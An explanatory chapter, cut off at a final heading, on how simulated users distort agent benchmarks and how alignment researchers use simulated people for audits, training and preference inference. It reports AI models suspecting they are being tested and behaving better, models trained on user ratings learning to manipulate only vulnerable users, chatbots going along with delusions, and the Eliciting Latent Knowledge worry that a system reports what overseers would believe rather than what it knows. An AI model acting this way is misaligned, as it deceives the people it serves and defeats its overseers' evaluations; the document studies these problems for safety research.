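In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o passed 67.0% of tau-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer reported a gain of nearly nine points for a new agent, it would look like real progress. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than tau-bench and may have seen the tasks in training, so it is unclear whether the pass rate rose because it played the customer better or because it already knew the tasks.

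Seshadri and colleagues ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both the customer and the agent. They then chose three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five, and had people play the customer in these 18 tasks. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed four tasks each.

The agent passed 45.2% of tasks with American participants, against 50% with simulated customers. That looks like a close match, but only because errors in opposite directions cancel. To prevent this, Seshadri and colleagues used a calibration error, which adds up the differences at each level without regard to their sign:

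$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the success rate at difficulty level *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of human conversations at that level. The error was 15.1 percentage points for the American participants. The agent had never passed the hardest tasks with a simulated customer, but it passed them 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks it had passed 60% of the time in simulation, it passed 39.0% of the time with people.

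Part of the result for the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% will fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so a few such tasks could easily end up in the "never passed" group. The same effect can't explain the result for the moderate tasks. The average success rate over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so chance in the selection would tend to raise the moderate tasks' success rate slightly above 60% on a repeat, not lower it to 39%. However, each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could shift its result considerably.

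The fit also differed between groups of people. This table compares participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |

The error was largest for speakers of African American and Indian English, but the groups were too small to rank precisely. Each had about 40 people, which gave roughly 27 conversations at each difficulty level. In a group of that size, even a perfect simulator would show an error of about 5 points by chance. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

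The gap between the two American dialects is better established. Across all ages, the agent passed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English (p < 0.001, after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty). The 50% pass rate with simulated users is about right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, but only 22 speakers of African American English were in that age group. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American English were Black, so the study cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

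Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too little work into helping customers who misread a question or leave something out.

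Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as people. Telling them to be sparing with politeness reduced the calibration error for the Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American English, but increased it for the other two groups. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but many tasks would have moved by chance even with the same prompt, because a task with a 60% success rate passes exactly three of five runs only about 35% of the time.

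### Disclosure, clarification and pushback

Roboticists speak of a sim-to-real gap when a robot that works in simulation fails in the world. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the equivalent gap between simulated and human users on all 165 tau-bench tasks. The study recruited 451 people in the United States, collected three human conversations per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

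Simulated customers gave more information per message than human participants did. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, compared with eight for the person. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b's messages contained an average of 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages.

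When asking for or confirming something, some simulators sounded more hesitant than people, and others sounded more certain. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8b expressed uncertainty in 3.0% of its messages and used phrases such as "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

Simulators also pushed back less. When the agent found the wrong booking, one participant replied "Wrong reservation", and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which booking it needed and told the agent to go ahead with a different change. It proposed a new approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and simulators in general used less accusatory language. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on disclosure, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues searched for certain words in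 all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, however, GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often than people did (8% against 12%).

General-purpose simulators tend to make the agent's job easier than people do. GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of tasks with people, a higher share with most of these simulators, and 77.8% with the most lenient. It passed less than 63.6% with each of the four models trained specifically to imitate people, including UserLM-8b. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction following, not greater realism. For example, UserLM-8b sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. GPT-4o also scored lower when UserLM simulated the user than when GPT-4o did, but that doesn't necessarily make the lower score more accurate.

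Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined four measures of behaviour, the calibration error, and the agreement with people's ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Comparing one group of human participants with another gave a score of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models did not reliably score higher.

The index's separate parts are more informative than its total. Two groups of people differed by a calibration error of 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was also 8.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 8.6, yet both were among the less human-like simulators, with overall scores of only 60.3 and 61.9. A simulator can therefore produce about the right success rates without behaving much like a person. The human participants talked only to GPT-5.2, so it is unknown whether the success rates would also be about right with a different agent.

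Prompting for more human behaviour did not solve the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show uncertainty, push back and get frustrated. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

The human data also has limits. Participants were acting out a customer's problem rather than solving their own. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. Real customers face no such screening, so the study may understate how unruly they are.

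### Rating the agent

After each conversation, participants rated the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had language models rate the same conversations, so differences between the two sets of ratings don't depend on how simulated users talk. GPT-5.1's average rating of how human the agent seemed was 1.11 steps above people's on a three-option scale, which is more than half the scale. It also rated the agent's general performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Other models showed broadly the same pattern.

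Talking like a person and rating like a person were quite separate skills. Of the 31 simulators, Claude 3 Haiku's ratings agreed best with people's, but its conversational style was the least human.

Participants also disagreed with tau-bench's automatic check. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. The check is sometimes wrong because it accepts only one final state of the database when another would have satisfied the customer. Participants may also be wrong at times, since someone told that a refund is coming cannot see whether the agent entered the right amount. The automatic score and the ratings therefore measure different things.

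### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

Developers often need to know which agent is better, and not exactly how good each one is. A simulator with inaccurate scores can still answer that question. The table shows invented success rates for three agents:

| Agent | Real users (%) | Lenient simulator (%) | Uneven simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 82 | 59 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 58 | 78 | 61 |

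The lenient simulator scores every agent 20 points too high, which leaves their ranking correct. The uneven simulator's scores are never wrong by more than 3 points, but the errors differ enough between agents to reverse the ranking.

If simulated users shift two AI agents' scores by the same amount, the error does not change which agent ranks higher. The ranking is wrong if the errors favour the worse agent by more than the true gap between the two.

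A simulator can favour a careless agent even if it is equally polite and forthcoming with every agent. Suppose that one agent asks for every missing detail and another guesses. Real customers leave things out, so the second agent often guesses wrong. A simulated customer who volunteers everything leaves nothing to guess, which raises the second agent's score by more than the first's.

Neither of the studies above can test this, because each had people talk to a single agent.

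### Simulators with deliberate faults

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, examined rankings and whether existing tests of simulators would detect a bad one. They used real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps, games and logos. To replay a session with a different agent, they gave a simulator the person's opening message and a profile of their goal, requirements and writing style.

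They then damaged the simulator on purpose in ten ways, and replayed the same sessions with the damaged and undamaged versions. Some of the faults came from earlier papers and some from problems they had seen in 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 replays. Others were defects that any test ought to catch. A set of measures caught a fault if at least one of them gave the damaged version a reliably lower score. The table shows the results for measures adapted from three earlier studies:

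| What the damaged simulator did | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stayed dissatisfied because of the original agent | caught | caught | caught |
| Approved broken work | caught | missed | missed |
| Stopped too early | missed | missed | caught |
| Gave all requirements at the start | caught | caught | caught |
| Pursued a different goal | missed | caught | missed |
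| Dropped the user's requirements | missed | missed | caught |
| Wrote in another style | caught | missed | caught |
| Helped the agent debug its code | caught | caught | caught |
| Switched language | caught | caught | missed |

The biased simulator had instructions to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. It kept the user's goal, requirements and style in every conversation. Most of the measures assess conversations one at a time, by asking whether the user sounds human or sticks to the profile, so they can miss a bias that shows only when the simulator's treatment of this agent is compared with its treatment of the others. People who read the damaged and undamaged versions side by side did little better, identifying the biased one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

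Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also found little sign of the favouritism in their measures of behaviour. They detected it by checking the ranking directly. They scored each agent by how often users accepted its work or ended the session, minus how often users corrected or rejected it. They then compared the simulated ranking with one from real users by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In the invented table, the lenient simulator has a τ of 1 and the uneven one has a τ of −1.

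Favouritism lowered τ by 0.04, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.08. SimulatorArena's ranking measure also fell, by 0.03, but its interval just included zero, so τ caught the fault and SimulatorArena's measure narrowly missed it. The proposed set of measures caught all ten faults, but it was designed in response to the failures of the other measures, so it still needs a test on faults that somebody else invents.

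Simulated users that approve broken work are perhaps a more worrying case. The combined scores from all three earlier studies were higher for simulators told to do this, and ordinary simulators also do it without being told to. In one session, the user wanted a name, logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If this happens often, good and poor agents get similar scores.

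Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six ordinary simulators on 351 real sessions with nine agents. The simulator from SimulatorArena agreed best with the real users' ranking, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real users did (τ = 0.67). The simulator that behaved most like real users as a population was worse at ranking the agents, with 26 pairs in the same order (τ = 0.44), though a difference of four pairs could be due to chance. The real users' ranking is also imperfect, because it comes from different sessions for each agent and the same language model labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users.

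### What a simulated test can support

Simulation is most useful for testing the same agent repeatedly. If a new version fails tasks that the old version passed with the same simulator and prompt, something has probably gone wrong. The developer still has to read the conversations, because the simulated user alone caused 40% of the failures in Seshadri and colleagues' sample.

Simulation can also support the claim that one agent is much better than another, particularly if several simulators agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most simulators are similarly polite and reveal information early. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds.

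A human check of this kind must be large to confirm small differences between agents. For two agents that pass about 60% of tasks, a developer would need roughly 90 human conversations with each to detect a gap of 20 points reliably, and about 1,500 with each to detect a gap of 5. Many published comparisons between agents rest on differences of only a few points. A simulated test cannot confirm differences that small, since changing the simulator alone moved GPT-4o's score by nine points.

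A simulated success rate also does not estimate how many customers an agent will help, how satisfied they will be, or which groups it will serve badly. Estimating these requires data from people in the relevant groups. The calibration method from the previous section can reduce the number of people needed, but the developer has to apply it to each agent separately because a simulator's error may differ between agents.

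## Simulated people in alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and how to detect when they don't. Researchers use simulated people to provoke bad behaviour in a model before release, and to give assistants practice. They also need models of people for two problems that are more theoretical: inferring what someone wants from their actions, and getting an AI system to report what it knows instead of what its evaluator would believe.

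### Auditing with a simulated user

Some bad behaviour appears only after many turns. An assistant may question a paranoid belief at first and then go along with it by the sixth message. Detecting this requires a persistent user, and human testers can hold only a limited number of conversations.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates auditing. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. In one published example, the user is a hospital patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them through an IV drip. In another, the user seeks a murder plan under cover of writing fiction. A language model called the auditor writes the user's messages and invents the rest of the target model's surroundings, including the target's standing instructions and the results of any software tools it uses. If an approach fails, the auditor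 can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An LLM judge then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as how much the target deceived the user or encouraged a delusion.

Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seed instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on most scales. Anthropic cautions that absolute scores are rarely useful, because they depend on which situations the researcher chose, but considers comparisons between models generally informative. It has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

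Unlike an ordinary user, an auditor is looking for a failure. Early auditors asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or badgered the target into behaviour that matters only if it arises unprompted. Better instructions reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

Petri is meant for exploration. Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a known behaviour occurs. It works in four stages: it analyses a description of the behaviour, generates scenarios, simulates the user and the tools in each one, and scores the result from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. One of the first benchmarks compared 16 models on delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's false beliefs. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

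The result also depends on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues instructed some models to have odd habits and checked whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. For a habit called "increasing pep", the two groups differed by about 6 points with most simulators, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the simulated user failed to draw the behaviour out.

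### Simulated patients

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used Petri to test how chatbots treat psychiatrically vulnerable people. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. The 30 simulated users each talked to nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

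Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning behaviour from the chatbots, and those with obsessive–compulsive disorder drew the least. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims drew significantly less than the vulnerable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, close to the minimum. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst.

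So Sonnet 4.5 was both the simulated user and the safest chatbot. To check for bias, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that using models from the same family doesn't explain its lead. That is probably right, but they retested only Sonnet 4.5, so nobody knows how the other chatbots would have scored with GPT-5 in these roles.

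Concerning behaviour also increased as the conversations went on. Some of this increase comes from the design. The simulated user stopped once it had provoked a clear failure, so those conversations always ended on a bad turn. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that one turn affects the next. In each conversation, the researchers took the first reply that scored at least 7 and replaced it with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also safer, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

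To check realism, 27 clinicians provided 488 ratings of single exchanges, averaging 4.15 out of 5. They called only 1% clearly artificial. Their ratings of the chatbots' behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the LLM judge's, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. Microsoft AI employs one of the study's authors and paid for the clinicians' ratings. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine studied.

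Plausible messages do not show how patients behave over a whole conversation. The simulated users had instructions to steer towards a safety failure, and Weilnhammer and colleagues say they did not calibrate them to real patients. The scores therefore describe how chatbots respond under pressure, and the rate of harmful replies to actual patients could be much lower. The researchers call their findings a "risk floor" because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles. That seems fair for the kinds of harm, but not for their frequency.

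*Lost in Delusion* (2026) isolates the effect of a delusion more directly by putting 30 simulated people through the same three courses of distress, with and without a delusional belief. Human annotators' labels agreed well with the intended level of distress (weighted kappa of 0.81) but less well with the intended delusion (0.57), so some of the delusions were evidently hard to recognise. *SimAI* (2026), which also simulates vulnerable users, recommends comparing such findings with conversations in which experts play the patient and, where ethical, with real conversations.

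### When the user gives the test away

In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the simulated user that people don't change their minds the way the user had, and that it suspected it was being tested to see whether it would agree with anything. According to Fortune (2025), such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and so appear safer than it is. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no such remarks in their conversations, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

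The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two things that can make a model suspect it is being tested: the task and the environment, which includes the user's behaviour. A test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it unusual authority, but the user can still be plausible. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one seems unrealistic. Together with more realistic seed instructions, the classifier reduced how often Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. In some of the new scenarios, the models missed the temptation because it was buried in mundane details, which makes a model look safer, just as suspicion does.

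A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and counting only stated suspicions misses these cases. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead showed the target model an audit transcript next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about 50% of the time. They also tried to make the audits more realistic by using the target model as a critic. The auditor wrote four versions of each action and revised each one twice using the critic's advice, and the target model then picked the most realistic version.

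| Target model | Ordinary audit wins (%) | Audit with critic wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |

The critic helped with every model, but all four could still usually tell which transcript was real. Unrealistic users are only part of the reason. On coding tasks, running the target inside real coding software raised the audits' win rate on Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% without the critic.

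The more realistic audits also found different problems. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work, and both Claude models agreed more readily with a sympathetic user who pushed back once. GPT-5.5's behaviour became less concerning. Ahlqvist and colleagues think much of the change probably occurred because the realistic users made subtler requests and built up to them more gradually, which could affect even a model that didn't suspect a test. The Claude models may also have behaved better in the ordinary audits because they suspected they were being tested.

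Developers can avoid unrealistic simulated users by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of the replayed ones. It classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but these were exam questions, coding tasks and staged dilemmas, so the figure doesn't measure how unrealistic simulated users are.

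Replay also helped forecast how models would behave after release. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate by a factor of 21.

Replay is less suited to the harms that simulated patients are meant to reveal. It tests one reply at a time, so it can't show how a delusional user would react to the new model's answer. It can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. A simulated user can continue for ten turns and have any vulnerability the researcher chooses, but its conversations don't show how often a harm will occur, which replay can estimate for common harms.

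### Training an assistant on simulated conversations

Simulated users can also help to train an assistant. The usual rewards in post-training judge one reply at a time, which favours an immediate answer over a question. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead rewards a reply for the conversation it leads to:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t, m)}\left[R^*(t, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here *t* is the conversation so far, *m* is the assistant's reply and *g* is the user's goal. A simulator generates several possible continuations *f*, and *R\** scores each complete conversation by how well it serves the goal. The reward is the average score.

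Suppose a user asks for a letter of complaint but doesn't say what went wrong. If the assistant drafts a letter at once, the simulated conversations end with an average score of 0.6. If it asks what happened, the simulated user explains, and the average is 0.8. The assistant therefore gets a higher reward for asking, although the draft may look more helpful on its own.

This depends on how realistic the simulated user is. If 30% of real users would leave when asked a question, and their conversations scored zero, the average for asking would be 0.56, and drafting at once would score higher. Simulated users tend to be more forthcoming than people, as the comparisons on tau-bench showed, so training on them could teach an assistant to ask questions too often.

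The danger is greater when the reward is the simulated user's approval. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom approved of manipulative or harmful replies. The models reliably learned to give such replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

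A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate a manipulative reply 0.9 and an honest one 0.5, while everyone else rates the manipulative reply 0.2 and the honest one 0.7.

| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.696 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.214 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 0.704 |

If the model can tell users apart, it can target the vulnerable ones with no downside in its interactions with the others. A tester who tried the model as an ordinary user would notice nothing wrong. The researchers also tried to remove the behaviour with further safety training and with LLM judges that filtered the training data. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

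The researchers had made the simulated users vulnerable, so the experiment shows that a model will learn through training to find such a weakness if it exists, but not how many real people have it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. That reward was similar to the one in the experiment, but the updated model flattered users in general rather than targeting vulnerable ones for manipulation. Williams and Carroll later worked on OpenAI's replay method.

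Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, train an assistant on simulated conversations without rewarding it for the user's approval. Their simulator keeps a written record of the user's state, including goals, values, mood and current concerns, and updates it at every turn. The user's messages are based on this record. A second model, the Oracle, reads the same record before it answers the user. Let *u* be the user's profile, *h* the earlier conversation, *s* the old state, *s′* the updated state, *m* the user's message and *a* the answer. The probability of a turn is then the product of three steps:

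$$P(s', m, a \mid u, s, h) = \underbrace{P(s' \mid u, s, h)}_{\text{new state}} \; \underbrace{P(m \mid u, s', h)}_{\text{user's message}} \; \underbrace{P(a \mid u, s', h, m)}_{\text{Oracle's answer}}$$

The assistant in training, called the student, sees the conversation but not the state, and learns to write the Oracle's answers by ordinary next-token prediction. It has to pick up on whatever hints of the state appear in the user's words. Its training set had 8,244 examples, about 60% of which were questions about the simulated users rather than conversations with them. The table gives the gains in percentage points for three small assistant models:

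| Model | Following a user's stated or implied preferences | Predicting a character's beliefs | Predicting a character's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.4 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +40.9 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +26.6 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

All three models became much better at following preferences, although the trained Qwen model scored only 56.8%, far below GPT-5 mini's 90.8%. OLMo got worse at predicting what characters in a story would believe and do, so learning to accommodate a user doesn't necessarily improve reasoning about other people's minds.

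The main results include no test with live users. They also include no model trained on the same conversations but with answers from an assistant that couldn't see the state, so it is unclear how much the Oracle's access to the state contributed. Wang and colleagues stress that the recorded states are settings of the simulator, not measurements of anyone's mind.

The method may also fail to teach an assistant when to ask a clarifying question. Suppose a user wants help preparing for a job interview. In 70% of the simulated cases that fit her words, she wants the job, and in the rest she is applying only to please her parents. The Oracle has access to her real motive and answers accordingly. A student that learned perfectly from those answers would respond as if she wanted the job 70% of the time and as if she were only pleasing her parents the other 30%, although a question might serve her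 better. CollabLLM's reward can favour asking that question, so combining the two methods might work better than either alone.

### Inferring wants from choices

An assistant for real people has to infer their goals, whereas the Oracle can read those of a simulated user. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, describes this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

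To learn from the person's choices, the machine needs a model of how choices reflect preferences. A common one is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

where *R(a)* is the value of option *a* to the person and β is how reliably they choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a negative β they tend to choose what they value least.

Consider a woman who smokes on nine evenings out of ten. All of these accounts predict that exactly:

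| Value to her of smoking, minus value of not smoking | How she chooses | Chance that she smokes |
|---|---|---|
| +2.2 | Mostly follows her preference (β = 1) | 90% |
| +22 | Barely follows her preference (β = 0.1) | 90% |
| −2.2 | Acts against her preference (β = −1) | 90% |
| −1.0 | Mostly follows her preference, but habit adds 3.2 in favour of smoking | 90% |

A simulator based on any of these accounts would have the lowest possible loss, 0.325 nats. But an assistant that accepted the first account would make sure she never ran out of cigarettes, while one that accepted the last would help her quit.

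*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) argues that any behaviour is compatible with many different preferences if one can also choose how the person turns preferences into actions. More observations don't help, because the competing accounts predict the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help either. The account in which people always do exactly what they want is very simple, and so is the one in which they want the opposite and always fail to get it. A realistic account has to describe both what people want and the mistakes they make, so it is probably more complicated than either.

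Asking the woman what she wants doesn't settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. If she says she wants to quit, someone has to decide whether she means it or is saying what she thinks others want to hear. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's preferences all the time, but argue that they rely on shared assumptions to do it, for example that a chess player who loses their queen probably didn't intend to. They argue that a machine would need such assumptions too.

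Another reply is to learn people's typical errors from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated decision-makers in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). One way is to start with tasks whose goal is already known, so that any departure from the goal must be an error. Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate planning method that lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Even with a planning method that avoided this loss, researchers would still have to assume that people make the same kinds of error when their goal is unknown.

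Better simulators help with only part of this problem. They predict choices more accurately, but the woman's choices are already perfectly predictable on all four accounts. Language models may help in another way, because their training text contains many descriptions of regrets, temptations and mistakes, from which a model can learn what people generally count as an error. An assistant that used this knowledge would rely on the assumption that people are usually right about their own mistakes, which is reasonable for smoking but less certain for choices that few people have written about.

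### Reporting what a human would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera, but the system can predict events in the vault that the camera doesn't show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the people see nothing wrong, although the system may well contain the information that the diamond is gone.

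One could train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people are confident of the answer. But two different ways of answering would do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the system knows. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the camera picture and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, but when the thief uses the photograph, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

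Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people are fooled in 20 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator matches 98% of their answers and the human simulator matches all of them. Without the mistakes, the two would tie, and which one the system learns may then depend on which is easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center considered penalising answers that take a lot of computation, in the hope that simulating a person would take more computation than reporting the facts. But it could not rule out that the human simulator would take less.

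Better human models become a disadvantage here. A system that can't predict people would have to learn to do so before it could become a human simulator, so direct translation might be easier. A system that already predicts people well needs little more to become a human simulator, and it can even allow for people's misunderstandings and the evidence they usually overlook. The training methods in this report are meant to produce this ability to predict people.

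Alignment researchers could use a good simulation of the people who evaluate an AI system to look for cases in which those people would be fooled, and improve the evaluation before relying on it. Accurate models of people are also needed for audits that use simulated users and for assistants that infer people's goals.

There is some evidence that a system's knowledge can be recovered when its answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually still identify the correct answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the classifiers against known correct answers, which nobody has for the cases that matter in the vault.

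In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should look for ways to build advanced AI systems that don't model people, partly because human checks on such a system would be more independent of it. Building a language model this way would mean giving up most of its training text, because people wrote it.

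## Whether predicting speech requires understanding intent and social context

Kumar and Garrabrant's worry assumes that a system which predicts people well contains a model of their beliefs and aims. Gandhi and colleagues assume the same in a more hopeful spirit. They claim that a model which accurately anticipates the next turn of a conversation must implicitly reason about the speaker's intent, beliefs and social context. The argument has three premises:

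1. What people say depends on their intent, their beliefs and the social setting.
2. A predictor that is accurate across enough situations must represent whatever changes the reply.
3. Training on likelihood rewards such representations.

If all three hold, a model trained on enough real speech should come to represent intent, belief and setting. "Understanding" here means only that something inside the model varies with the speaker's intent and changes the predicted reply accordingly, which leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

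### Different reasons for the same words

Few people dispute that a listener's answer depends on what they think the speaker means. "Are you free on Saturday?", for example, can be an invitation, a request for help with moving house, or small talk. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes interpretation in general as requiring the listener to infer what the speaker believes and intends at that moment.

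Inferring a speaker's intent is uncertain. A woman who answers an invitation with "I'm busy on Saturday" may be busy, dislike the person who invited her or be short of money. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes observers as considering several combinations of goals, beliefs and plans, and giving each a probability based on how well it explains what the person did.

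As in the example of the woman who smokes on nine evenings out of ten, a predictor can ignore differences in motive that don't affect behaviour without losing accuracy. The first premise therefore supports the claim that a predictor models what people say for various reasons, but not necessarily that it models all their reasons.

### What an accurate predictor has to represent

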